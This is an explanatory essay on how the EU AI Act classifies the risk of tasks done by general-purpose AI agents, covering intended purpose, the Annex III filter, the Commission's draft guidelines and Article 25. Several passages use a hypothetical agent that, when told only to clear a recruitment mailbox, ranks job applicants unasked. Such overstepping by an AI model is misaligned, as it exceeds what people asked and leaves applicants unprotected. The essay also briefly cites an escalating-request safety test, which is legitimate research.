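# Who decides which risk category a general-purpose AI agent's task falls under

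## What is use-based risk classification, and why do general-purpose agents strain it?

Use-based risk classification is a method of regulation that ties legal duties to what a product is for. Software that ranks job candidates would carry heavy duties, even if the same code carried almost none when used to rank holiday photographs. The best-known example for artificial intelligence is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and EU lawmakers amended it in July 2026.

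The method works well for software with one job but much less well for a general-purpose agent. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a mailbox, with limited human direction. It can move from a harmless task to a regulated one within minutes. Someone or something then has to decide which category the new task falls under, and the Act contains no procedure for doing this task by task.

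### How the AI Act sorts AI, and why by use

The Act has four risk levels. The top level covers nine prohibited practices. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and generating intimate images of people without their consent.

The high-risk category sits below the prohibitions and carries the main duties on testing, documentation, logging and human oversight. A system can fall into it in two ways. The first is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU legislation listed in the Act's Annex I and needs an outside body's assessment, as many medical devices do. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and justice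 and democratic processes. A system on the Annex III list can be exempt under Article 6(3), known as the filter, if it does only minor work such as a narrow procedural task.

The next level covers transparency. People should know when they are dealing with a machine, and providers must mark synthetic content. The Act imposes almost no duties for anything else, and the Commission expects most AI systems to pose little or no risk.

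The reasons for classifying AI by use go back to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The proposal aimed to limit legal intervention to "concrete situations where there is a justified cause for concern", and to impose costs only where a system was likely to threaten safety or fundamental rights. It was also meant to fit existing product-safety law, so that whoever already assessed a medical device or a toy could assess its AI in the same procedure. Finally, it was meant to outlast particular techniques, so it used a single broad definition of AI and left room to adapt as new concerns appeared. A law written around neural networks, for example, would have covered many trivial products and missed harmful ones that worked differently.

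Product-safety law, though, rests on the assumption that a product's maker knows what it is for. Belgium raised an early doubt about this in comments that the Council of the EU (2021) gathered from member states, warning that AI systems "can be repurposed for various uses". Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, listed the draft Act's heavy reliance on intended purpose as one of its shortcomings.

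Parliament and the Council responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing summarizes the resulting law as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The chapter puts duties on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral as makers of models, but it does not settle whether a customer who uses one of those models to process a folder of CVs is doing recruitment.

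### Providers, purposes and agents

Much of the dispute depends on a few definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider is the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, except in private life. A firm that builds an AI tool for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer.

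A system's intended purpose is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of that use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Classification therefore depends first on what the provider says about the system, not on what a customer's staff type into it on a given day.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a given use as either part of the intended purpose or misuse. If a vendor consistently describes its product as a tool for checking invoices, a manager who pastes CVs into it is misusing it, even if that was predictable. Open-ended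 products are harder to classify, and the draft guidelines would interpret a broad, unrestricted description as including high-risk uses.

A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. A general-purpose AI system is a product based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. For example, OpenAI's GPT models are general-purpose models, and ChatGPT, which puts an interface around them, is a general-purpose system. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending an email or changing a record, as well as answering questions.

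The Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a statement on its help desk for the Act, acknowledges that people use the term inconsistently but finds broad agreement that an agent takes in information from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment. It concludes that agents are not a separate category of AI under the Act. A typical agent contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it has an interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change this position. It includes the words "Agentic AI" in a residual technology code, which assessment bodies use to state what kinds of system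 they are competent to examine.

Some researchers think this approach misses what is new. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of eleven legal and policy frameworks, places the novelty in a loop: the agent acts, observes the result and picks its next action. By this definition, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older and smaller one has plenty if it runs in such a loop with permission to write to a database. Osmond and Jego argue that because nobody programs the individual steps, the developer cannot foresee any of the intermediate actions, and a static intended purpose is the wrong tool.

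That goes too far, because a developer who cannot predict the exact sequence of clicks can still foresee that staff will eventually ask an office agent with access to HR files to look through some CVs. Osmond and Jego themselves criticise the UK's data protection regulator for worrying about agents whose purposes are "too wide", arguing that an agent's instructions and tool permissions strictly bound what it can do. If so, the provider and the customer can foresee a good deal about which kinds of task are possible, but they cannot know in advance which of those tasks will come up at a particular company, or when.

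### Four tasks in one morning

For example, a company of 400 people might license an agent from a software vendor and give it access to email, files, the HR system and a browser. The vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. In one morning, the agent might summarise a contract, sort 120 job applications into "interview", "perhaps" and "reject", answer an employee's question about a drug dose, and check a server for a known vulnerability, each for a different member of staff.

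The contract summary matches no listed use, so it stays in the Act's lowest risk category, apart from any transparency duties. Sorting the applications falls in the employment area of Annex III, where CV-sorting software is the Commission's own standard example. The dose question borders on EU medical device law, which Annex I lists, so the Act's product route can lead to the high-risk category. The server check falls outside the eight Annex III areas, which do not include cybersecurity as such. The closest regime is dual-use export control, which covers goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses.

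The sorting still falls under Annex III even if a recruiter reads the three piles and makes the final choice. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines to mean that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change the purpose and area the system is intended for.

The model, the licence and the vendor's documentation were the same for all four tasks that morning. This is awkward for the Act, because it classifies whole systems rather than individual tasks. If recruitment is part of the agent's intended purpose, the whole agent is high-risk, and the vendor must meet the full set of duties for a product used mostly for contracts and calendars. If recruitment is not part of it, the agent stays outside the category and may sort 120 people without the testing, logging and oversight that lawmakers thought such sorting needed. The company may itself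 become the provider by changing the agent's purpose, but the duties it then takes on still apply to the whole system.

Requests in real work also tend to be less clear than those in the example. Suppose the HR manager instead asks the agent to clear the backlog in the recruitment mailbox. The agent reads the applications, flags the strongest and drafts refusals to the weakest. To finish this unregulated task, the agent has ranked applicants, which is a regulated task that nobody asked it to do.

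### Three moments and five possible deciders

Someone can set a task's risk category at three moments. Before sale, the provider writes the documentation and decides what the product is for. At deployment, the company using the agent signs the contract, connects the agent to its systems and chooses its permissions. During use, the agent receives requests and acts on them.

Classifying a task later provides better evidence but leaves less time to weigh it. Before the agent is sold, there are months to decide, with lawyers and test results available, but there are no tasks to examine. Once the agent has opened the applications, the task is visible, but the decision has to come within seconds unless the agent stops and waits for a person.

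Some of an agent's tasks are easier to predict at deployment than others. Giving an agent access to the HR system strongly suggests that it will handle job applications, although holiday requests need the same access. The question about the drug dose didn't require access to any system, so nobody could have predicted it from a list of permissions.

Five candidates could decide which risk category a task falls under, and the information available to them varies a good deal. The first two are the provider and the deployer. The third is a runtime classifier, which is software separate from the agent that assigns a category to a task or action while the agent is working. The fourth is the agent itself, which could judge its own task (self-classification). The fifth is a public authority. In the EU this is usually the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply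 with EU law, but the Commission's AI Office takes over that role for many systems whose maker also makes the underlying model.

| Possible decider | Before sale | At deployment | While the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design, test results and its own marketing, but no customer's tasks | The contract, the customer's sector, perhaps the connected tools | Requests and actions, if it hosts the agent and the contract lets it look |
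| Deployer | Only what the vendor publishes or discloses | Its own departments, data, planned uses and permissions | What staff ask for, if it keeps logs and someone reads them |
| Runtime classifier | Only the categories and test examples its makers chose | The company's settings and the list of tools | The request, the files opened and the actions taken, but not what staff do with the result |
| Agent | Nothing about the customer | Its instructions and the tools within reach | The request, its own plan and the intermediate results |
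| Public authority | Registrations, and documents it asks for | Little, unless someone complains | Usually nothing live; records afterwards |

Under the draft guidelines, providers are responsible for the assessment, and market surveillance authorities supervise it. This is disputed. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT determines its specific use, and therefore defines its intended purpose. The argument makes sense because the user knows what the tool is being used for, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends and specifies.

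Neither a runtime classifier nor an agent has legal standing to decide a task's risk category, and a person or company has to answer for what it decides. Lawmakers have given runtime software a smaller role, listing runtime guardrails and content classification in the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation among the safeguards a provider could use to stop a system from generating unlawful intimate images. Recognising a forbidden output is a narrower job than working out whether reading CVs amounts to recruitment.

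### When the high-risk rules apply

No authority can yet enforce the high-risk duties. Article 1(40) of the amending regulation postpones the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers blame the delay on late technical standards and slowness in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The original prohibitions, the duties on general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties already apply.

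Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will come under them only if their design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company's agent that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore keep sorting job applications outside the high-risk rules as long as its vendor made no significant changes to its design.

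## How does the EU AI Act let providers classify an agent with no fixed purpose?

Under the AI Act, the provider makes the first classification before the agent goes on sale, and no authority has to approve it. Much of the work is comparing the provider's own description of the product with the list of uses in Annex III. When a provider offers an agent for any office task, the result depends heavily on how the provider has worded its documents. In May 2026 the European Commission proposed a reading of the Act that would limit how much a provider can gain from careful wording.

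### The self-assessment, step by step

The provider first has to determine its system's intended purpose under Article 3(12), in practice by reading its instructions, sales pages and technical documentation together. In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission asks for a description that covers the system's functions and leaves "no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use". A provider whose system suits several settings should describe each of them, since any one could make the system high-risk.

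Under Article 6(2), the provider then checks whether that purpose includes a use in Annex III. The use must match one of the specific entries listed under the annex's eight area headings. Nobody can extend these entries by analogy, so a missing use stays out until the Commission formally amends the list, which it must review every year. Point 4(a), under employment, covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that analyse and filter job applications. An agent that orders laptops for new employees matches no entry, even if it works for the department that hires them.

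Small differences between tasks can decide whether they fall under an entry in the Act's high-risk list. The entry on credit covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. In the European Commission's example, a system that scores companies from their balance sheets is not covered, as long as the provider does not also intend it to evaluate individuals' personal finances. An office agent working through a customer list could assess a company in one row and a person in the next. The provider can't wait to see whether this happens, because it has to judge the intended use before sale. If even one intended use is listed, the system is high-risk, even if no customer has tried that use yet.

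A provider whose system matches an entry on the high-risk list can still avoid that classification under Article 6(3), which exists because some listed systems don't do enough to influence a decision. This exemption doesn't apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission's draft illustrates roughly as follows.

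| Condition | Work that could qualify | Work that would not |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Turning scanned papers into text, filing school applications by grade, marking exact duplicates | Labelling papers "useful" or "less useful", scoring, ranking |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Polishing a finished text, flagging contradictions in it | Proposing a substantially different result |
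| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Pointing out anomalies in a teacher's past grading | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) A task preparatory to an assessment | Indexing files, giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide a particular case |

The Commission regards these four conditions as exhaustive, so a provider can't argue that its system is harmless for any other reason. It also wants each condition read narrowly, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. Many providers may find the filter tighter than they expected, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing for businesses, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Human review cannot take a use off the Annex III list, and it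 counts here only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption at all. Profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, since it need not involve any prediction or judgement. In an example from the European Commission, a recruitment tool looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions. This could meet condition (c), but the tool also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and loses the exemption.

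An agent that sorts applicants into "interview", "perhaps" and "reject" cannot qualify for the exemption from high-risk status. Its task is not narrow and procedural, because it ranks the applications, or preparatory, because it evaluates each case. Even if it met one of the conditions, it would not qualify, because judging people's suitability for a job from their CVs is profiling, which rules out the exemption.

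A provider that relies on the filter has to write down its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. The assessment should give the intended purpose, the Annex III entry it matches, the filter condition that applies, and why the system does no profiling. The 2026 amendments kept both duties but reduced the information a provider has to enter in the database. EU lawmakers call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in recital 22 of the amending regulation. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

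Both duties apply only to systems that match an entry in Annex III. If a provider concludes that its agent's intended purpose includes no listed use, it has nothing to register, and Article 6 does not require it to write down its reasons. For the vendor of a general-purpose agent, this is much more attractive than claiming an exemption. It is also harder to check, because the agent won't be in the database where the Commission encourages customers to look up exempted systems before buying.

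### When a broad description counts as a high-risk purpose

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that they had been due in February. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, predicts that market surveillance authorities will start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider who departs from it will need to document its reasons.

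Paragraph 12 covers systems with many purposes. If a provider's documents present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would consider its intended purpose to "also encompass high-risk use cases", which would make the system high-risk. This would apply in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. The relevant documents include the manual, contracts, terms of service, usage policies and advertising.

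Under the same paragraph, a provider that advertises its agent for everything cannot rely on a line in its terms of service forbidding high-risk use if its examples or positioning promote such uses. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials.

All this is still a proposal. The European Commission's help-desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists the text as a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026, ahead of formal adoption. No final version seems to have been published by early December, although Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt one before the end of the year. More specific advice on agents may follow. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that members of the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes business and non-commercial representatives, discussed agents on 16 November as a possible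 subject for future work.

### The same agent under two sets of documents

Suppose two vendors sell the agent from the 400-person company, with the same model and the same connections to email, files and the HR system.

The first vendor's website advertises the agent as a colleague for every department. A demonstration video shows it shortlisting candidates, and the manual explains how to connect a recruitment mailbox. The terms of service forbid any high-risk use under the AI Act. Under paragraph 12, that clause does not exclude recruitment from the agent's intended purpose, because the video and manual encourage customers to use it for recruitment. Point 4(a) therefore applies, the filter is unavailable because the agent profiles applicants, and the whole product is high-risk.

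The second vendor describes its agent as an assistant for contracts, calendars and invoices. In its manual, sales slides, usage policy and contract, it states that customers may not use the agent to screen or rank job applicants, and it excludes the other Annex III uses just as specifically. Its advertising shows no HR work. On the Commission's reading, the agent's intended purpose includes no listed use, so it is not high-risk. If a recruiter then tells it to sort 120 applications, it will do the same work as the first vendor's agent and make the same mistakes. Legally, the recruiter's use is misuse, or a change of purpose that could make the customer a provider under Article 25.

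Many real documents will fall between these two. A promise of help "with any task" literally covers recruitment. "A drafting and research assistant" sets some limit, but a recruiter might well consider assessing CVs to be research. Paragraph 12 contains no worked example of a limit that is specific enough.

The paragraph also does not require the second vendor to make the agent refuse recruitment tasks. It covers only what the provider writes and shows, so a vendor can exclude recruitment in its documents while the agent can still do it. European Union lawmakers were stricter in the new ban on AI-generated intimate images. A provider breaches that ban if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and it has not put reasonable safeguards in place, even if its documents prohibit them.

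A user who asks the second vendor's agent what it can do may get a list that includes shortlisting candidates. Paragraph 12 does not mention a system's own answers, but an authority could plausibly treat them as the provider's statements, and more users will see them than will open the manual. A vendor that wants its exclusion to hold would be wise to test its agent's answers about what it can do.

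### Linked actions and the loss of the filter

An agent can reach a regulated result through steps that each look minor. For example, one component extracts the text of CVs, a second compares it with the job description, and a third drafts the refusals. The text extraction alone would probably pass the filter. But the European Commission would judge the components together if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and paragraph 75 of the draft extends this to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions". This is meant to stop providers from escaping the rules by splitting a product into modules that look harmless.

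Under paragraph 90, a component of such a combination cannot use the filter even if it meets one of the four conditions. It is unclear how broadly this applies. Paragraph 90 can be read as denying the filter to any part of an agentic system, whereas paragraph 75 covers linked actions only if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, so the drafters probably meant paragraph 75 and its narrower rule. Paragraph 76 also supports the narrower reading, since it keeps the filter available for procedural functions that are genuinely separable from a high-risk system.

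The difference would matter to a vendor whose agent only files job applications by vacancy and flags incomplete forms. Under the narrower reading, the vendor can argue that this is a narrow procedural task, register the system and carry on. The literal reading rules out that argument because the product is an agent. The final guidelines need to correct the cross-reference and state which rule applies.

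Neither paragraph covers the case where an HR manager asks an agent to clear the backlog in the recruitment mailbox and the agent's steps add up to ranking applicants. If the provider's documents consistently exclude recruitment, the linked steps serve no intended high-risk purpose. An authority might try to rely on the words "joint outputs", but in paragraph 77 the European Commission accepts that a system cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2) unless its intended purpose includes a listed use. The rule on linked actions therefore applies to a provider that sells a recruitment tool in pieces, but does much less about an agent that assembles one in the course of other work.

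### The exemption the Council wanted in 2022

Lawmakers had considered a similar rule before. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no category for general-purpose systems and treated every system listed in Annex III as high-risk. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a negotiating text that added Articles 4a to 4c. Article 4b would have required general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk systems, or as components of them, to meet the high-risk requirements once the Commission had specified how those requirements would apply.

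Article 4c exempted a provider that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think customers might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to prevent more of it.

The final Act replaced these articles with the chapter on general-purpose models. Paragraph 12 brings back much of their structure, since a broadly capable system again starts in the high-risk category and the provider can again remove it by excluding high-risk uses. But the Council's test depended partly on what the provider knew, while the Commission's depends on whether the provider's documents are consistent.

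If the second vendor saw in its logs that a third of its customers used the agent to sort CVs, it could hardly have defended its exclusion under Article 4c, the Council's rule, and would have had to act. The wording of paragraph 12 appears to preserve the exclusion as long as the vendor does not advertise the agent for recruitment. The Council's rule was better here, at least for vendors that host their agents and can see what customers do with them. Its weakness was that a strict authority could have rejected almost every exclusion, because any vendor of a capable agent has some reason to think that customers will misuse it.

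### May an authority look past the documents?

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) analyze how the Act applies to agents. They say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category by describing its agent's purpose differently, or whether authorities may consider how customers actually use the agent. They worry that agents with serious effects on people could fall outside the Act's main duties, and they welcome the draft guidelines as "much-needed clarity".

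Paragraph 12 only partly clarifies the matter. It would let an authority look past a disclaimer, but only to the rest of the provider's own materials. It does not address the harder question of what an authority should make of consistent documents that customers consistently ignore. Gardhouse and colleagues summarise the paragraph a little too generously. In their version, a bare disclaimer fails where the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The European Commission's condition is that the provider's presentation "effectively provides for or promotes such uses". Few disclaimers would pass the first test, because almost any capable agent can feasibly sort CVs. Under the second, a vendor's disclaimer has a fair chance of holding if the vendor does not mention recruitment.

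Conversely, a provider could argue that paragraph 12 goes beyond the Act. Under Article 3(12), the provider specifies the purpose, so a purpose the Commission "deems" to exist is one nobody specified. Article 6 also does not make a system high-risk because of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The new ban on intimate images gives this argument some support, because European Union lawmakers wrote a separate test for foreseeable results when they wanted them to count there. They also described the intended purpose as "determined by the provider" in a recital on safety components adopted seven weeks after the draft guidelines appeared.

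The best defence of paragraph 12 is that it mostly interprets what the provider has said. A vendor that offers help with any task has offered help with recruitment, and since the definition of intended purpose includes promotional material, the vendor can't use its terms of service to exclude what it advertises. Foreseeability is then only evidence of how an ordinary customer would understand a broad description. This defence works well against a vendor that offers help with any task. It is less convincing where a provider's documents are merely vague, because the Commission would then be supplying a purpose itself. A court might well uphold the paragraph in the first case and not the second.

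Classifying a do-anything agent as high-risk also raises a practical problem, because its provider must then meet requirements that suit it poorly. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, accuracy requires a standard for correct answers, which many agents' tasks lack. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for instance, may have to balance efficiency, equity and local policy, and no single allocation is plainly right. The vendor of an unrestricted agent would face this problem for each listed use that its description allows, from marking exams to assessing visa applications, and would find it far easier to rewrite the description to exclude those uses.

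### Does paragraph 12 make nearly every general agent high-risk?

A general-purpose agent would be classified as high-risk by default. Vendors tend to advertise these agents for many kinds of tasks, and a vendor that changes nothing in its documents risks having sold a high-risk system without testing it as one. But vendors can easily avoid the default by changing those documents, and how many agents stay classified as high-risk depends on what vendors would have to give up to do so.

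A vendor that sells to recruitment departments would lose a lot by excluding high-risk uses. It would have to drop its demonstrations, customer stories and probably its sales team, while a competitor that accepted the high-risk duties could advertise freely to the same buyers. A vendor whose customers sort CVs only now and then would lose almost nothing, since those customers will buy the general licence anyway. Paragraph 12 is therefore useful against providers who market to high-risk customers while disclaiming responsibility for them. When a regulated task comes up only occasionally in ordinary office work, the paragraph mainly benefits providers who draft their terms better.

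The 2026 amendments give providers more reason to exclude high-risk uses. If a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to supply documents and technical access to help the customer comply. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty does not apply if the provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system in that way. One well-drafted exclusion can therefore relieve a provider of both the high-risk duties and the duty to help a customer who takes them on. A company that wants to use a general agent for recruitment, and is willing to comply with the high-risk rules, may then struggle to find a provider that will support it.

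In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The letter was about the most advanced models, but the concern is stronger for agents that fall outside the high-risk category because of their intended purpose, since their providers do not have to file a declaration.

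The Commission could partly fix this in the final guidelines by borrowing from Article 4c. An exclusion would count only if the provider took reasonable steps once it learned that customers were ignoring the exclusion. Vendors that host their own agents could meet this condition using records many of them already keep. However, it is doubtful that non-binding guidelines can impose the condition, because it was before lawmakers in 2022 and they left it out of the Act.

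## Who is responsible when a deployer gives the agent a high-risk task?

A vendor can keep recruitment out of its agent's intended purpose by excluding it consistently, but a customer may use the agent for recruitment anyway. Article 25 of the AI Act covers this by giving the provider's duties to whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The rule suits a company that sets out to build a recruiting tool. It is much harder to apply when HR staff happen to use a general assistant to compare candidates, and it barely works when an agent starts ranking people on its own.

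### What the 400-person company would take on

The current wording, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, applies to any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party. Under point (c) of the first paragraph, such a party becomes the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", expressly including general-purpose systems, and the system becomes high-risk as a result. A company can therefore become the agent's provider by using it on job applications, even if it leaves the software exactly as the vendor delivered it.

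The vendor then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", which presumably means this customer's copy, but remains the provider for its other customers. The company takes on the Article 16 duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems and other parties*. For a company whose agent sorts 120 applications, they would look roughly like this.

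| Duty | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Technical requirements | Assess the risks of ranking applicants, test the agent's accuracy and robustness, and arrange human oversight |
| Quality management | Set up written procedures for testing and changing the agent, and make named people accountable |
| Documentation and logs | Document how the agent works, and keep its logs where the company controls them |
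| Conformity assessment | Show that the agent meets the requirements before using it for recruitment, sign an EU declaration and affix the CE marking |
| Registration | Enter the system in the EU database |
| Correction | Fix or withdraw the agent if it does not comply, and prove compliance when an authority asks |
| Identification and access | Put the company's name and address on the system or its documents, and meet EU accessibility rules |

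Much of this depends on facts that only the vendor has, because the company did not build the agent and the logs may be on the vendor's servers. Timing is a worse problem. The conformity assessment has to come before the system goes into service, so the company is in breach within seconds if a recruiter's request changes the agent's purpose.

The company could do the assessment itself, because biometrics is the only Annex III area that currently involves outside assessment bodies, according to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation. With 400 staff, the company is too big to be a small or medium-sized enterprise, but it would probably qualify as a "small mid-cap", a class of slightly larger firms that the amendments added to the Act. Small mid-caps may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and their quality management has to be proportionate to their size.

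Unless the original vendor has ruled out high-risk use, the help it owes the company now expressly includes information about the agent's known limitations and failure modes.

### From a recruiting tool to an agent that drifts

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) examines several cases that differ in how deliberately a company comes to use an AI system for a high-risk purpose. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, published the paper in June. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series.

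In the simplest case, a company builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chat system it has licensed. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c) because it has changed what the system is for.

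Article 25 fits this case because the company chose the criteria, wrote the prompt and can test the tool on last year's applications before anyone relies on it. The company would probably be a provider even without Article 25, since it has developed an AI system and put it into service for its own use.

In another case, a company gives the same general system to all its employees as an assistant. HR staff still screen and rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider.

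Responsibility is hard to assign partly because it can be unclear whether a task is high-risk. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a system is more likely to be high-risk under the draft if it produces an output for each individual, contributes to a substantive decision and operates in the same decision context, such as recruitment. A side-by-side comparison of job applicants meets all three conditions. A summary of one CV is a less clear case, although leaving out a candidate's second language may well affect who gets an interview.

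It is also unclear whether the company has decided anything, since its management may have bought the assistant for drafting emails and never heard about the comparisons. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* raises the question of whether a single employee's misuse could turn an entire company into a high-risk provider. In it, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because a company might become a provider without noticing. A rejected applicant could then discover the AI's role through a data access request. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the Act sets lower ceilings for small firms.

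The same problem arises in education, another Annex III area, when university lecturers use the general system to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand against those solutions. No AI system grades the students, but if a sample solution is wrong, every student who answered correctly may lose marks.

Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, which would fit poorly with a law meant to be proportionate. The concern is fair, but a very high threshold would let a company avoid the duties by never writing its practice down. A better test would be whether the company has adopted the use. It clearly has if a manager tells staff to compare candidates this way or someone saves a shared prompt for it, but one recruiter's experiment does not count. The test should also cover practices that management ought to have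 noticed, because otherwise companies would have an incentive not to look.

In the last case, the vendor turns the system into an agent by adding planning, reasoning and the use of outside tools, and the customer connects the agent to internal software. The agent may then contribute to a high-risk purpose that nobody deployed it for. For example, when the HR manager asked it to clear the recruitment mailbox, it ranked the applicants as a step towards emptying the inbox.

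Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) "not well-suited" to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. The wording supports him, because the article applies only when a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party modifies the system's purpose. The agent is none of these, the manager asked for something else, and the vendor sold a tool for office work. An authority could attribute the ranking to the company, since the agent worked under its authority, or to the vendor, which added the planning features and could foresee what the agent might do with them. If it does neither, nobody had a provider's duties when the agent ranked the 120 people.

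Even if an authority decided that the company was responsible, the duties would be hard to apply. The agent's recruitment work might last four minutes and never recur, while a quality management system takes months to set up. A general-purpose system outside the high-risk category also has no documented purpose against which to measure a change, unlike a product that has passed a conformity assessment.

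### Who sets the purpose?

Lawyers disagree about who is the provider in these cases because they disagree about who sets a general system's intended purpose. If the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, the company is only its deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning someone to oversee the system.

If, as DLA Piper holds, the user sets a general tool's purpose, the user may take on provider duties under Article 25. But this view conflicts with the Act's definition of intended purpose, and it also fits Article 25 badly. Point (c) of that article refers to modifying the intended purpose of a general-purpose system, and if the user sets the purpose from the start, there is no earlier purpose to modify. Lawmakers evidently thought such a system already had a purpose before anybody used it.

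Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance makes a more careful version of the argument in CEE Legal Matters. A provider can say that it did not design its system for a high-risk use, and that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. Savova accepts that this defence fails if the provider's documentation refers to high-risk uses. This makes the documentation decisive, which is close to the Commission's position.

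At the other extreme, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, place the duties on the provider of the general-purpose agent. Their paper mainly reports a safety test in which a simulated office worker gives an agent a series of harmless requests and then a risky one. In the legal section, they discuss an employee who uses a general agent to filter job applications. They read the draft guidelines to mean that the purpose of such an agent includes every listed use that its provider has not consistently forbidden. They add that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, even if the employee started the task.

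Bisconti and colleagues' argument about human involvement doesn't work, because that principle concerns people who review a system's results, not a customer who puts the system to a new use. Article 25(1)(c) exists because a customer can change the purpose. Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that the draft's rule on linked actions could make all general-purpose models high-risk, but the rule covers linked actions only where they serve a high-risk purpose, as Arthur Cox notes, and it concerns systems rather than models. The rest of Bisconti and colleagues' reading is sound, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that the vendor carries the duties if it has not consistently excluded recruitment.

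Under the Commission's draft, who counts as the provider depends on the vendor's documents. If they leave recruitment within the agent's purpose, a customer that uses it for recruitment hasn't changed that purpose, and the vendor is the provider. If they exclude recruitment, that customer has changed the purpose and becomes the provider. For broadly marketed systems, the provider under the draft is a different party from the provider under DLA Piper's reading. DLA Piper says the draft largely confirms its view and calls this difference a "nuance", which understates it.

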